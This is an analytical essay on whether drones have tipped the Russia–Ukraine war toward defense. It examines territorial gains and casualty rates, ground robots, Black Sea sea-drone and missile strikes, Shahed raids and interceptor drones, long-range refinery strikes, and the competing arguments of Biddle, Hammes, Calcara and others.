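Some of the newsletter's evidence points the other way. In the last week of November, Russia gained 7.3 square kilometers toward Dobropillia and Druzhkivka, more than twice its recent weekly average, and another 14 near Kharkiv. Ukraine gained nothing that week, after taking 61 square kilometers in the previous three weeks. The ground was also starting to freeze, which makes it easier for vehicles to move.

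### Ground robots

Robots could reduce an attacker's casualties by crossing the kill zone in place of soldiers, as Scharre proposed before the war. Most robots in Ukraine instead carry ammunition, food and water forward and wounded soldiers back. President Zelenskyy said in April 2026 that they had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months. That is about 240 a day, or one a day for every 4 kilometers of a 1,000-kilometer front. These missions help substantially with supply, but there are far too few of them to replace soldiers on foot.

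Armed robots are rarer. In December 2024 Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade reported an attack near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, that used only ground robots and FPV drones. In July 2025 the 3rd Assault Brigade said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its robots and drones without any Ukrainian infantry present. Its parent corps later reported that a robot with a machine gun had held a position for 45 days, returning regularly for ammunition and maintenance.

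These reports come from the units themselves, and units publicize their successes. The 3rd Army Corps also ran Operation Vivaldi, which featured new robot tactics, according to *Operation Vivaldi Is Back for Season 2* from the government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

Ground robots have problems that flying drones avoid. Mud, craters and debris stop them, and hills and buildings block radio signals near the ground. They are also slow. A robot moving at 6 kilometers per hour needs two and a half hours to cover 15 kilometers, and any drone that passes during that time can attack it.

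Robots can be useful and still cost more than the weapons that destroy them. Suppose a cargo robot costs 15,000 dollars and an FPV drone costs 500. If the enemy needs four drones to destroy the robot, it spends 2,000 dollars, so on these numbers an army following Scharre's idea would lose more than seven times what its enemy spends. An army short of soldiers may still gladly accept that loss, especially if the robot makes several trips before a drone hits it.

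Holding ground is a separate problem. A robot with a machine gun can cover a road or a field, but it cannot search a cellar for infiltrators or dig itself a better position. The robot in the 45-day case was used in defense, and a similar machine would help Russia hold ground just as well.

### The price of a square kilometer

Russia's losses rose as its gains shrank. Ukraine's General Staff counted 54,400 Russians killed or seriously wounded in October and 68,104 in November, both records at the time. h.ua reports an estimate of 449,404 for 2026 so far. Recruitment did not keep pace. *Putin's Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) cites economist Janis Kluge's estimate of about 29,000 new contracts a month, nearly 10 percent fewer than a year earlier. If half of November's casualties never return to duty, Russia permanently lost about 34,000 soldiers that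 month.

By Ukraine's count, Russia suffered about 380,000 casualties in 2026 through the end of October. Its net gain was about 120 square kilometers, so it suffered roughly 3,200 casualties per square kilometer, compared with about 86 in 2025 by CSIS's estimate. Most of this increase reflects Ukrainian counterattacks, which reduced Russia's net gain.

Gross gains give a fairer measure of how many casualties Russia takes to capture ground. By that measure, Russia took about 390 casualties per square kilometer in October and about 350 in November, when ISW counted about 197 square kilometers taken. The figure for 2025 was at most 86, because Russia's gross gains that year were at least as large as its net gains. Russia's casualties per square kilometer had therefore risen at least fourfold, if the casualty estimates for the two years are comparable.

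Counts of territory gained and lost in November differ more than usual. Lenta.ru reports that Andrey Marochko, a retired officer of the Russian-backed militia in Luhansk, claimed Russia took about 300 square kilometers. Kostenko (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій* ("Ukraine's forces managed to retake 88 km² in November"), describes November as Russia's fourth month of net losses in 2026. Marochko may be counting Russia's gains without subtracting its losses, but ISW's figure for gross gains is still a third lower than his.

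### A new phase or the same war?

In a May analysis, ISW announced that a new phase had begun. It expected the fighting to become less positional, with more maneuver in individual battles, until Russia adapted. It also wrote that neither army could yet maneuver on the scale of a campaign and that it was too early to tell whether Ukraine would restore maneuver. ISW urged Ukraine's partners to send more aid while the opportunity lasted, which is a reason to read its optimism with some care. In September, Revishvili (2026) was less guarded, writing in *Operation Vivaldi* that the offensive showed maneuver warfare was possible with careful planning, secrecy and ingenuity.

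In November, Meduza found "not even a hint of maneuver warfare" in the same offensive. Ukrainian forces had spent months "chipping away" at the defense, then advanced in small assault groups, mainly by infiltration. The pace and depth were typical of this stage of the war, and Russia used similar methods near Dobropillia.

ISW and Meduza are partly describing different battles, since ISW was writing about Oleksandrivka and Borova, where vehicles led some of the attacks. They also use "maneuver" differently. ISW applies it to single fights and Meduza to campaigns, so both can be right. Meduza relies mostly on published video, much of it released months after filming, and Ukrainian soldiers say they are withholding the details of a new tactic, so its record could be missing mechanized attacks. But a new tactic that produces an advance of ordinary depth and pace has not yet changed much.

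ISW's own territorial figures support Meduza. In October Russia seized or consolidated about 140 square kilometers and lost 167, according to Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026), which carries ISW's figures. In November it took about 197 and lost about 177. About 307 square kilometers therefore changed hands in October and 374 in November, or roughly 10 and 12.5 a day. In 2025 Russia's net gains alone averaged 13.2 a day. The front was therefore no more mobile in the autumn of 2026 than in 2025, but Russian and Ukrainian gains now nearly canceled out.

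Russia's attacks led to much heavier losses for the ground gained, while some of Ukraine's attacks succeeded. A technology that favored attackers in general should have helped both armies take ground with fewer losses. The difference looks more like a shift in the relative strength of the two armies, with Ukraine ahead in drones and planning and Russia short of men, than a shift in the balance between attack and defense. Ukraine's losses would be the best check, but reliable figures are lacking.

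A reasonable threshold for restored maneuver is an advance of at least 30 kilometers within about ten days, by units with vehicles, against a sector whose defenders have their drone crews in place. Without a threshold, any successful attack could count as a breakthrough. The distance is based on the kill zone, which reaches 15 to 25 kilometers from the front, so a shorter advance would leave the attackers under the same drones. The time limit is based on how long the defender's reserves take to arrive, which at Tokmak in 2023 would have been more than a week for the full force.

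Ukraine's 2022 attack at Kharkiv, which covered about 60 kilometers in five days, would easily meet the standard for depth and speed, but it came before the kill zone existed. The Kursk attack reached 30 kilometers but took three weeks, against a border Russia had barely defended. The vehicles at Oleksandrivka reached about two thirds of the required depth, and Vivaldi reached at most half of it, over months.

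## Sea, air and long-range strikes

The front line on land barely moved in 2026, but Ukrainian weapons hit warships about 400 kilometers from the front and an oil facility 1,500 kilometers from Ukraine's border. Russia launched more than 1,500 drones at Ukraine in one two-day attack. These campaigns test Hammes's forecast that defenders would gain the advantage at sea and in the air, as well as on land.

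### The Black Sea

When the invasion began, Ukraine had almost no navy, while Russia's Black Sea Fleet was aging but formidable, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine is shaping the future of drone warfare at sea*. Russian warships could blockade Ukraine's ports and threaten a landing near Odesa.

In April 2022 the fleet lost its flagship, the cruiser *Moskva*. Horowitz and colleagues credit a sea drone, a small uncrewed boat packed with explosives, but this is almost certainly a mistake. A senior US defense official said that week that two Neptunes, Ukrainian anti-ship missiles launched from the shore, had hit the ship (NPR, 2022). Russia at first blamed a munitions fire and a storm, but in January 2026 a Moscow military court convicted a Ukrainian commander over the sinking and said that two missiles had struck the cruiser (The Moscow Times, 2026). The court later deleted its press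 release, which Mediazona's *Battleship in court* (2026) calls the first such admission. Russia had no reason to invent a Ukrainian hit, and Ukraine's first large sea-drone attack came six months after the sinking.

That attack targeted Sevastopol, the fleet's main base in occupied Crimea, on October 29, 2022. The Russian-installed governor reported nine flying drones and seven boats. Ukraine later used such boats against ships at sea and said they sank the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* in March 2024. A British-made Storm Shadow cruise missile also damaged a submarine in dry dock at Sevastopol. Russia moved its ships to Novorossiysk, on its own coast, but Ukraine could still reach them there.

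Ukraine also armed its sea drones against aircraft. Around the beginning of 2025 they shot down Russian helicopters, and later that year they shot down Su-30 fighters with American Sidewinder missiles. CEPA reports that in January 2025 they launched small drones at air defense vehicles costing 15 to 20 million dollars each in the Kherson region. Russia also adapted. In December 2025 the commander of a Ukrainian sea-drone unit said that results had "likely reached a plateau," according to The Independent's *Sea drones are forcing Russia to retreat* (2025).

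Ukraine's next gains came from heavier weapons. In August 2026 its flying drones hit several ships in Novorossiysk, and Russia rearranged the moorings, probably to make targeting harder. On September 9 Ukraine attacked again with the Long Neptune, an enlarged version of the missile that sank the *Moskva*. *Long Neptune Strike* (Gossrow, 2026) used satellite images to identify damage to two frigates and a corvette, which was much worse than the drones had caused. Gossrow counted 17 Russian vessels in the region that could carry Kalibr cruise missiles, assuming all seven submarines can, and found only 8 still active. Damage had disabled six, and the closure of the Bosporus kept the other three out of the Black Sea.

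### Defending the coast by attacking ports

Hammes forecast that land-based weapons would dominate coastal waters but have less effect farther out. The first part holds up well. Ukraine has kept Russia's far stronger fleet away from its coast, which Horowitz and colleagues say has helped its grain exports. The second part has done worse, partly because the fleet retreated into a harbor. A moored ship is easier to hit than one at sea, even from several hundred kilometers away, because it stays where a satellite last photographed it.

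The campaign is strategically defensive, since Ukraine wants to keep Russia from using the sea against it. Tactically, a strike on Novorossiysk is an attack on a defended port, and these attacks seem to be cheap for the damage they do. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research center, finds that inexpensive boats did outsized damage to costly ships. As a hypothetical example, if a sea drone costs 300,000 dollars and it takes 15 to sink a patrol ship worth 60 million, the attacker spends 4.5 million dollars, or 7.5 percent of the ship's value.

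On those numbers, the balance favors attack if the aim is to sink ships, but not if the aim is to land an army, because the troops would have to travel in ships. Ukraine could not safely send a landing force to Crimea either. Cheap weapons have made the western Black Sea dangerous for both navies, which helps Ukraine more because Russia was the side with a fleet to use there.

The Black Sea also suits this strategy unusually well because it is small and enclosed, and Russia cannot bring in replacement ships through the Bosporus. A fleet in the open ocean would have more room to hide and could withdraw much farther.

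### Why neither side controls the air

NATO defines air superiority as the ability to operate at a given time and place without prohibitive interference from the enemy. Neither side has achieved it with crewed aircraft over the other's territory. The Institute for the Study of War wrote in August 2025 that dense air defenses had kept both sides from using planes against targets just behind the front.

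Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argue in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* that since the 1960s, radar and guided missiles have made the air so deadly that both attackers and defenders must hide while trying to find each other. A plane flying high is exposed to long-range missiles. If it flies low, it escapes most of them but comes within range of guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Defenders are also at risk because a radar reveals its position when it transmits, so to survive they have to switch it off, move it or rely on other sensors.

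In Ukraine, each army's air defenses were good enough to keep the other's pilots cautious. Russia's larger air force mostly stayed behind its own lines and released glide bombs from there.

Small drones flew anyway, partly because they are hard to find. The Earth's curvature hides low objects from a radar on the ground. A standard formula gives the maximum viewing distance in kilometers as about 4.12 times the sum of the square roots of the radar's and the drone's heights in meters. For a drone flying at 50 meters, that is 38 kilometers from an antenna 5 meters up, 50 kilometers from one on a 25-meter mast, and about 420 kilometers from a radar plane at 9,000 meters. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia mass-produces, flies at roughly 185 kilometers per hour and would cover the 38 kilometers in 12 minutes.

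The difficulty of replacing losses matters as much as detection. Losing a plane also means losing a pilot who took years to train, whereas a drone crew can launch another drone. Zagorodnyuk therefore describes the air as divided into layers. An army can keep enemy planes out of the upper layer and still be unable to clear drones from the lowest few hundred meters, so traditional air superiority would no longer guarantee that troops below could move safely.

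### Mass raids on Ukraine

Russia began using Shaheds in autumn 2022, typically launching a few dozen at a time. The table shows some of the largest raids since then, based on Ukrainian Air Force figures.

| Raid | Drones launched | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 25, 2023 | 75 | 74 (99%) | 1 |
| Nov 26, 2024 | 188 | 176 (94%) | 12 |
| July 9, 2025 | 728 | 711 (98%) | 17 |
| Sept 7, 2025 | 810 | 747 (92%) | 63 |
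| May 13–14, 2026 | 1,567 | 1,473 (94%) | 94 |

These raids are exceptional, and the last one took place over two days. In April 2026 Zagorodnyuk put recent raids at almost 1,000 drones a night. "Stopped" includes drones that Ukraine jammed or lost from radar, and a few that strayed abroad. Many of the drones in the later raids were cheap decoys, so the stopping rate for armed drones could be lower than the rate in the table. The Air Force also has an interest in reporting success.

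Even if the figures are right, the damage grew despite the high interception rate. Ukraine stopped more than nine in ten drones in every raid, but the number that got through rose from 1 to 94. Garfinkel and Dafoe's missile model produces the same pattern, although the comparison is loose because Russia spreads its drones over many targets.

The raids also wear down Ukraine's air defenses, making it easier for other weapons to get through. CNAS (2024) found that Russian drones used up Ukraine's interceptor missiles, located its air defenses and may have drawn some of them away from the front. At that time jamming was the most effective way to stop drones. Russia kept changing the drones' design, and CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes parallel factories running competing design programs, which is less centralized than Russia's usual approach to weapons.

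To track the drones, Ukraine attached microphones to mobile phone towers across the country. Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) explain in *Countering the Swarm*, a CNAS report on American drone defenses, that microphones emit nothing and so do not reveal their position as radars do. But microphones have a short range, so a country needs many of them.

### Interceptor drones and the cost of a raid

A Patriot interceptor costs several million dollars, while a basic Shahed drone costs at least $35,000. Zagorodnyuk notes that when nineteen Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, intercepting them cost far more than the drones were worth.

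Ukraine found a cheaper option in small, fast drones that crews steer into attacking drones. The Sting, one of the most common, costs about 2,300 dollars and has commercial parts and a 3D-printed body. According to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), Stings shot down more than 300 drones in the May 2026 attack, and interceptor drones of all kinds destroyed around 30 percent of the attack drones. Interceptors also destroy reconnaissance drones and Lancet loitering munitions near the front. By March 2026, more than 200 Ukrainian drone pilots had gone to the Persian Gulf to help defend against Iranian drones.

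Even if it takes three Stings to destroy one Shahed, the defender spends $6,900 against the attacker's $35,000. This reverses the cost problem Scharre described in 2014.

The defender pays for whatever the surviving drones destroy, so comparing weapon prices is not enough. If a drone costs 35,000 dollars and has a 6 percent chance of getting through, Russia spends about 583,000 dollars for each one that arrives. A raid can still make sense if the average hit does more damage than that, for example by destroying a large transformer. In July 2025, when about 2 percent got through, the cost per arriving drone was roughly 1.5 million dollars at the same price.

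The defender also has to cover a lot of ground. If one interceptor crew can protect everything within 20 kilometers, covering the four fifths of Ukraine that Russia does not occupy would take about 380 crews, and each could handle only a few drones at once. Russia can choose one route and send a hundred drones along it. Ukraine does not need to cover every field, but its cities, power stations and arms factories are widely scattered. Interceptors this small also cannot stop ballistic missiles, and a faster attack drone could outrun them.

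### Bomber bases and refineries

Ukraine's best-known strike on Russia avoided most of these defenses. On June 1, 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near air bases deep inside Russia. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, including long-range bombers. US officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. The Lowy Institute (2025) estimated that each drone cost a couple of hundred dollars and that the strike did billions of dollars in damage.

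Ukraine's true costs were much higher, because preparation took about a year and a half. Still, even by the American estimate, this was a very cheap way to destroy bombers that Russia no longer builds. The operation closely matches Hammes's warning that drones hidden in shipping containers could reach air bases almost anywhere. It may be hard to repeat, because it relied on surprise and on planes parked in the open. A country can search trucks and build shelters, but doing both at every base would be expensive.

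By contrast, refineries cannot be moved or hidden. Ukraine attacked the oil terminal at Tuapse, on the Black Sea, four times between April 16 and May 2, 2026. On April 29 it hit an oil pumping station near Perm, 1,500 kilometers from the border, and burned six of its ten storage tanks. In May it struck the Ryazan refinery with what Russian authorities called hundreds of drones, and then the heavily defended Moscow refinery, which reportedly halted work for a time, as Kirichenko notes. Drones had also hit Primorsk and Ust-Luga, Baltic ports that had handled about 45 percent of Russia's seaborne crude exports. The Primorsk strikes reportedly burned $200 million worth of oil (Fortune, 2026).

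Reuters estimated that the strikes cut Russian crude production by 300,000 to 400,000 barrels a day in April, about 3 to 4 percent of a normal output of roughly 9 million. Kyiv Post's *Night Flights in Moscow, FSB on the Beach, Mad Scientists* puts the loss of refined fuel at about 20 percent and reports that a raid on Moscow made Russia fire hundreds of air defense missiles in one night. But Russia's oil revenue was higher than a year earlier, because war in Iran had raised prices and the United States had temporarily eased sanctions. Despite the serious damage, Russia still had the money to keep fighting that spring.

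*Do current trends in drone technology favor offense or defense?*, a March 2024 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argued that drones make fixed and mid-priced assets more vulnerable, which can help either side. It suggested that the advantage goes to countries that can withstand losing such assets or replace them quickly. The refinery campaign fits that argument. It shows that attackers can do damage cheaply, but not that they can take and hold territory with acceptable losses.

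### Do air defenses beat drones?

*Will the Drone Always Get Through?* (2022), by Antonio Calcara, Andrea Gilli, Mauro Gilli and Ivan Zaccagnini, makes the strongest pre-2023 case against drones as an attacker's weapon. It examines whether armed drones heavier than 600 kilograms can systematically penetrate modern air defenses. It does not compare costs, which Calcara and colleagues consider too hard to measure.

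They dispute that such drones are difficult to detect. The Bayraktar TB2 has a 12-meter wingspan, wider than an F-16 fighter's. Radars normally filter out slow objects, but operators can change the filter, and a slow drone is an easier target for guns. Flying low helps less against radars on masts or aircraft. Stealth would make drones harder to detect, but it requires expensive design and materials, which defeats the purpose of a cheap drone.

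They also doubt that attackers could overwhelm the defense with numbers, because defenders can jam drones, use guns as well as missiles, and deploy large numbers of drones themselves. They imagine autonomous interceptors forming an "aerial minefield." They argue that earlier writers ignored improvements on the defender's side, not that defense will always win.

The war confirmed their judgment of large drones. They report that Russia shot down eight or nine of Ukraine's roughly 20 TB2s early in the war. Once Russia had organized its air defenses, a Ukrainian pilot called the drones "almost useless." Interceptor drones also support the argument that defenders can use large numbers of drones, although people still steer most interceptors.

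But the study left out drones under 600 kilograms, on the grounds that their limited range and payload made them useful at most in single battles. The drones that did most of the long-range damage in this war were well below that limit. A Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms and flies more than 1,000 kilometers.

Russia's experience is a harder test of the broader argument, because Calcara and colleagues cited its air defenses as a success. In Syria, Russian Pantsir and S-400 systems disabled more than 150 drones between 2018 and 2020, many near a single air base. In 2026 Russia had to protect refineries, ports, factories and airfields across a vast country, and similar systems did not keep drones away from the Moscow refinery.

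The study's figures help explain why. A Pantsir's cannon can fire 750 rounds, which last 18 seconds at 2,500 rounds a minute. If every two-second burst destroyed a drone, the vehicle could shoot down nine with its cannon and 12 more with its missiles before reloading. Stopping a raid of 100 drones on one refinery would take five vehicles, even if they never missed. Russia cannot put five at every site, and Ukraine chooses which to attack.

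The contest between hiding and finding also favors the attacker when the defender loses radars faster than it can replace them. In March and April 2026, Ukraine's mid-range strikes targeted nearly 80 Russian air defense and electronic warfare systems, according to Kyle Glen of the Centre for Information Resilience, an investigative group. Glen warned of a "cascading failure," in which each loss makes the next raid easier.

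Defense has done well in Ukraine by the study's standard, since more than 90 percent of drones fail to reach their targets. Whether it has done well on cost depends on what the remaining drones hit. A 6 percent success rate would be disastrous for an air force flying crewed bombers, but a country can sustain it for years with drones that each cost as much as a car.

### Lasers and microwaves

Hammes expected lasers and high-powered microwaves to protect air bases. Calcara and colleagues included them among weapons that would let defenders keep firing without running out of ammunition. Unlike a laser, a microwave beam can disable the electronics of several drones at once.

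Neither laser nor microwave weapons are publicly known to have played a significant part in defending Ukraine or Russia. In September 2025 Pettyjohn and Campbell considered microwaves the best technology against swarms but still listed them as emerging. They urged the Pentagon to move the most promising systems into programs of record, meaning regular, funded purchases. Calcara and colleagues had identified obstacles including dust, which weakens laser beams, and large, heavy batteries, which make the weapons hard to move.

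Interceptor drones have taken over much of the role that Hammes assigned to lasers, which was to give defenders a cheap way to shoot down targets. They can still run out, because they depend on supplies of small motors, cameras and trained pilots. A working microwave weapon would remove that limit at fixed sites that already have a large electricity supply, such as refineries and power stations.

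## Whether drones caused the stalemate

Drones are the common explanation for the static front in Ukraine, but the Western Front froze without them in the First World War. Frank Sobchak, a retired US Army colonel, attributes the stalemate to drones and compares it to that war in RFE/RL's *Ex-US Army Colonel Says Ukraine War On The Cusp Of An AI Revolution*. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Stalemate Is Not Checkmate in Ukraine* (2023) recounts how the French expected new artillery tactics to bring victory in 1917, but a German innovation, defense in depth, stopped their attacks.

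Mines and trenches, infantry shortages, badly coordinated attacks, weak air power and limits on Western aid could also have held up the armies in Ukraine. If these would have stopped both sides even without drones, the front matches Hammes's prediction largely for reasons other than the ones he gave.

### Biddle's case

Stephen Biddle argues that how armies fight matters more than their weapons. In his account, modern firepower has been able to destroy troops in the open for more than a century. Armies survive it by using cover and concealment, spreading out, and combining infantry, tanks and artillery so that each protects the others. Defenders also arrange their positions in depth and hold back reserves. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. They are difficult, and an army may manage them on one front and fail on another.

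Attackers usually break through quickly only against what Biddle (2022), in *Ukraine and the Future of Offensive Maneuver*, calls a "permissive opponent," whose line is shallow, badly prepared, short of reserves or poorly motivated. Germany broke through Allied lines three times in the spring of 1918, and the first of those offensives had a million soldiers and only nine tanks. In 1943 and 1944, tank-heavy attacks at Kursk and in Normandy failed against deep defenses. Iraqi, Iranian and Ethiopian attacks later stalled in the same way.

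The first year in Ukraine fits this pattern. Russia's thin defense at Kharkiv collapsed, while its deep defense at Kherson delayed the Ukrainians for more than a month. Both armies used drones throughout, so drones alone can't explain the difference.

Biddle's best-known evidence comes from a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* article, which he summarized for *Military Times*. Many people saw heavy tank losses in Ukraine as a sign that tanks were obsolete, so he compared those losses with earlier ones. The Ukrainian and Russian figures below come from his October 2023 Council on Foreign Relations webinar, *Military Strategy in the Contemporary World*.

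| Army | Period | Tanks lost, as a share of those it had at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, at Amiens | four days in 1918 | 98% |
| Germany | 1943 | 113% |
| Germany | 1944 | 122% |
| Soviet Union | 1943 | 109% |
| Soviet Union | 1944 | 80% |
| Russia | first year in Ukraine | about 50% to 96% |
| Ukraine | first year of the invasion | somewhat over 50% |

(A share can exceed 100 percent because factories replace tanks during the year.) Few people argued in 1918 or 1943 that the tank was obsolete.

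Biddle did the same for artillery. He assumed that Ukrainian guns caused 85 percent of Russian casualties and used the Ukrainian Defense Ministry's casualty count. That gave about eight Russian casualties per hundred shells, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. The long-term trend, a rise of roughly 0.05 a year from two in 1916, predicts about seven for 2022, slightly below Biddle's estimate. If Ukraine's count was a third too high, the true figure was six, below the trend. Either way, Biddle finds no sudden jump that drones or networked targeting might have caused.

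He attributes this to armies adapting. Russia jammed guided rockets, for example, and soldiers on both sides dispersed and hid. He also thinks the public overrates drones because soldiers post videos of hits but not of misses or of camouflaged positions where the camera shows nothing.

After Ukraine's 2023 offensive failed, Biddle wrote a second essay for Foreign Affairs, *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*. It names Russia's orthodox defense in depth as the best explanation for the failure, according to the Saltzman Institute's *Stephen Biddle in Foreign Affairs*. Biddle writes that the Russians had been permissive opponents at Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson in 2022 but no longer were by late spring 2023.

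### The same measures in 2026

Biddle's figures cover a period when artillery did most of the killing. A rough version of his calculation for drones gives a similar result. In autumn 2025, Ukraine verified hits on about 16,000 Russian soldiers a month and used more than 200,000 drones a month, or at most eight hits per hundred drones. In 2026, it claimed that drones killed or seriously wounded about 27,600 Russians a month. The Hoover Institution estimates that Ukraine uses 9,000 drones a day, which works out to about ten casualties per hundred drones. The casualty figures are Ukrainian claims, and the drone totals include some that never attack people. Still, these figures give no sign that one drone is vastly deadlier than one shell was in 2022.

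Shells in 1944, though, often fell on units of a hundred or more, while drones in 2025 mostly targeted soldiers alone or in pairs. Since the rate of casualties per shot was the same even though the targets were far more scattered, dispersal protects soldiers less than it did.

Price helps explain why. In the webinar, Biddle pointed out that a guided artillery shell costs about 100,000 dollars. Firing one at a platoon makes sense, but an army that fires them at foxholes holding one or two soldiers will run out of shells before it has hit every foxhole. This was a good argument in 2023, but NSI's *The Changing Character of Warfare* (2025), the slides from a July 2025 talk by Hammes, lists a homemade drone with a range of 10 to 15 kilometers at 400 dollars. An army can buy 250 of these for the price of one guided shell. Even if four in five fail, it spends 2,000 dollars for each drone that arrives,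 which is cheap enough to use on a single soldier.

Loss rates are also a flawed way to judge a weapon because they show what happens after an army has adapted, and adapting can leave it unable to advance. An army that keeps its tanks far from the front, as Russia did by 2025, loses very few of them but can't use them to exploit a gap. Biddle could answer that armies have always given up speed for protection, and the fighting of 1916 supports this. The dispute is then about how much more speed they give up now, which tank losses don't measure.

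Ben Connable's book *Ground Combat* (2025) supports Biddle with data from 423 combat incidents. According to Antonio Salinas, an army officer who reviewed it for the Modern War Institute, the book finds that ground combat has changed remarkably little since the Second World War. The review also discusses failed forecasts, including General William Westmoreland's prediction in the late 1960s that battlefields would be under constant surveillance and an army could destroy anything it located. Those failures are a good reason to be skeptical of similar forecasts about drones. But Connable's cases run from 2003 to 2022, so they end just before drones became numerous enough to test those forecasts.

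### Hammes after the invasion

In *Game-changers*, published two months before Ukraine's summer offensive, Hammes (2023) starts, like Biddle, from the fact that more than 90 percent of each side's equipment dated from the 20th century. Most of the war therefore looked old, so Hammes studied the small modern part. Stormtroopers and tanks were also a small fraction of the German and British armies in 1918, yet they showed how the next war would be fought.

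Hammes found three changes that together favor the defender: a command system that connects almost everyone, near-constant surveillance, and large numbers of precise weapons. He expected them to make attacking much harder, though not necessarily impossible.

He also answered the claim that better cooperation between infantry and tanks would have saved Russia's columns in 2022. Infantry traditionally protects tanks by keeping missile crews out of range. Against a missile that reaches 800 meters, infantry would have to form a ring 5,000 meters long around the tanks, which would take 500 soldiers spaced 10 meters apart. Against the Javelin, which reaches 4,000 meters, the ring would be 25,000 meters long and take 2,500 soldiers. This somewhat overstates the problem, since tanks rarely need protection from every side and artillery or smoke can suppress missile crews. But longer missile range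 still makes the old method harder, however well an army trains.

Hammes was right that cheap, precise weapons would multiply. But he thought large numbers would require much more autonomy, because no army could easily train thousands of pilots, and Ukraine and Russia did train thousands. Maxar Technologies, which sells satellite images and so had an interest in the subject, supported the paper together with two defense companies, Elbit Systems of America and SAIC.

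Since then, Hammes has sounded more certain at some times than at others. *The Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense?* (Hammes 2024) has a question mark in its title, but its summary describes major advantages for defenders on land, in the air and at sea. The abstract of *Rising Dominance of the Tactical Defense* (Hammes 2025) puts the truth between continued offense dominance and a new period of defense dominance. Six months later, the NSI slides described defense as dominant on land and in the air, and the picture at sea as mixed.

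The slides also rank technology as the least important of four influences on how wars are fought, after economic, political and social ones. Hammes and Biddle therefore agree that weapons matter only through the societies and armies that use them, but they disagree about whether current weapons have changed the odds between two competent armies.

### Are drones only a substitute?

Nick Carter, a former head of Britain's armed forces, argues in *A New Way of Warfare Requires More Than New Tech* (2026) that Ukraine uses drones mainly to make up for missing artillery and infantry, and that drones have so far produced stalemate and attrition. He compares them to the first tanks, which armies used in 1916 to protect infantry crossing open ground. The Allies did not learn to combine tanks properly with other arms until 1918.

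Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, go further and call drones a symptom of static fighting. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which, by one historical argument, dominated because the Roman institutions that had produced disciplined infantry were gone. They argue that Russia could not coordinate its forces or win control of the air, so it settled into static fighting, where drones work well. In their view, an army that moved quickly and had strong air power would overrun the drone crews or drive them back. A year earlier, they had seen drones as the front edge of a military revolution. They admit that Western analysts, including themselves, may have judged Russia too quickly by a standard that prizes maneuver and low casualties.

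Zagorodnyuk rejects the idea that drones are a "poor man's airpower." Ukraine turned to them because it could not contest the air in the usual way, and its lack of infantry sped up their adoption. But he argues that the methods it developed are also useful to richer armies, including NATO's. To critics who point out that Ukraine still needs artillery and armor, he replies that earlier military revolutions did not make all older weapons redundant either.

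Russia's behavior supports his view. Russia had more aircraft, soldiers and shells than Ukraine, yet it still built a huge drone force and made drone crews central to its offensives, so scarcity can't be the whole reason it also relied on drones. The symptom theory also doesn't explain why Ukraine's own attacks stalled, unless Ukraine shares Russia's weaknesses.

Drones also cause trouble for armies that have spent heavily on defending against them. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) reports that Ukraine has built an integrated, layered air defense and still cannot protect its troops or its rear. Iranian drones have kept attacking American and allied sites in the Middle East, but strikes on bases are weak evidence of whether American brigades could cross a kill zone.

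The drone share of casualties is weaker evidence that drones caused the stalemate than it looks. Ukraine's military command attributed 96 percent of the 35,351 Russian casualties it claimed in March 2026 to drone strikes, according to the Irregular Warfare Center. An analyst interviewed for ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War* considers about 80 percent a decent estimate, but explains it partly by Russian tactics, since drones are the efficient weapon against soldiers who advance in ones and twos, while artillery still does most of the killing when infantry attacks in large numbers. But Russian soldiers advance in ones and twos largely because drones spot and hit bigger groups, so the tactics count only partly against drones as the cause.

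Drones can be causing the stalemate even if they are a substitute for artillery shells. If the front would have frozen just as hard had Ukraine received all the shells it wanted, then drones were not necessary for a stalemate, but they would still be causing the current one.

### Drones against massed troops on either side

Erik Davis, a US Army special forces colonel, thinks the argument over offense and defense misses the main change. In *Drones and the Changing Character of War* (US Army War College, 2025), he says that an army needs massed troops both to take a position and to hold it, and that cheap drones kill massed troops in either role. He quotes Jack Watling, who said of the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, "I don't think it's a defense-offense issue."

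Davis explains the change with two models of combat. The first, which Frederick Lanchester developed during the First World War, applies when many weapons fire continuously at targets they can see. A side's strength then grows with the square of its numbers, so concentrating troops gives a large advantage. If 200 soldiers fight 100 equally good ones to the end, the larger side wins with about 173 left (the square root of 200² − 100²).

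Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer, modeled combat with missiles, which arrive in salvos. In a simplified version, the number of targets lost is the number of missiles that get past the defenders divided by the number of hits needed to destroy one target. If ten vehicles can each stop two drones and one hit destroys a vehicle, twenty drones destroy nothing, but thirty destroy all ten vehicles. Under these conditions, a weaker force that sees the enemy first can wipe out a stronger one, so staying dispersed and hidden is often better than adding vehicles.

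Davis thinks both models apply, at different moments. Troops should disperse while they cross the wide area where drones can find them. Once they have suppressed the enemy's drones around the objective, they can gather, and Lanchester's logic briefly applies again. After taking the position, they must scatter before the enemy's drones come back, because an infantry company that stays together may win its attack and then lose everything.

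This is a convincing description of the fighting, but it doesn't mean the balance is neutral. An attacker has to gather enough troops to push the defender out, and if that fails, the defender keeps the ground. In the illustration based on Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, halving the number of troops each side could gather at one point let the defender close the front with half as many troops. A danger that is equal for both sides can therefore still hinder taking ground more than keeping it. Davis is right that the advantage belongs to whichever army is holding a position at the time, and both armies lose it when they attack.

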